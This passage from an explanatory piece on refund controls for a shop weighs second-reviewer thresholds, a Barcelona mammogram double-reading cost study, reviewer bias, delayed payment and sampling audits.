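| Proposals | Second reviews per 1,000 | Break-even if independent | Break-even if ρ = 0.5 |
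| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 200 | $310 | $600 |
| Not flagged | 800 | $3,000 | $5,600 |

The shop could therefore set a low threshold for flagged refunds and a high one for the rest. An unflagged $4,800 refund would need a second vote if the reviewers were independent, but not if ρ were 0.5.

All of this depends on the flag picking out the cases that the first reviewer gets wrong. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016) used data from a Barcelona programme in which two radiologists separately read 28,636 scans. Double reading found 148 cancers, 11 more than the first reader alone would have found. It also produced 42 more false alarms, and each extra cancer detected cost about €16,700.

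Posso and colleagues then calculated the effect of using a second reader only for women at their first screening, about a fifth of the total. The second reader would have found only one of the 11 extra cancers, at a cost of more than €53,000, even though first scans should be harder to judge because the radiologist has no earlier images for comparison. A shop that sends every first-time customer's claim to a second reviewer could likewise catch few extra errors. It would do better to check what past refunds wrongly approved by one reviewer had in common.

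Reviewers may behave differently once they know that a case is suspicious. Ordinary screening had caught 61% of the cancers used in the *Reader bias* test. In the test, where half of the scans showed cancer, detection rose to 81%, but false alarms rose from 2% to 33%. A second reviewer who sees only flagged refunds might also catch more bad ones and refuse many more good ones.

### Delayed payment and later sampling

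After one person approves a refund, the shop could wait two days before paying. This needs no extra review, but it only helps if new information can arrive during the wait, such as a warehouse report that the returned sofa is undamaged or a complaint from the real owner of a hacked account. Roberts compares the friction of dual approval to a time-delay safe, which makes it harder for robbers to hurry their victims. Waiting doesn't hurt a customer who sent a forged photograph and has no sofa to return, but it delays every honest customer's refund by two days.

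Auditing a sample of refunds after payment costs less than a second vote but reduces losses by less. With one approver, the shop pays about 912 of the 1,000 proposals, including 10 bad ones. Re-examining a tenth of them at $8 each costs about $730 and covers one bad refund on average. If each bad refund is $4,800, the auditor recognises 80% of them and the shop recovers half the money, it gets back about $1,900. An independent second reviewer would cost about $8,900 and prevent $38,400 in losses.

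A random sample also helps the shop estimate how many bad refunds its reviewer approves. But with about one bad refund in every 91 audits, the estimate will be rough for a long time. The shop could measure the reviewer's miss rate sooner with planted test cases.
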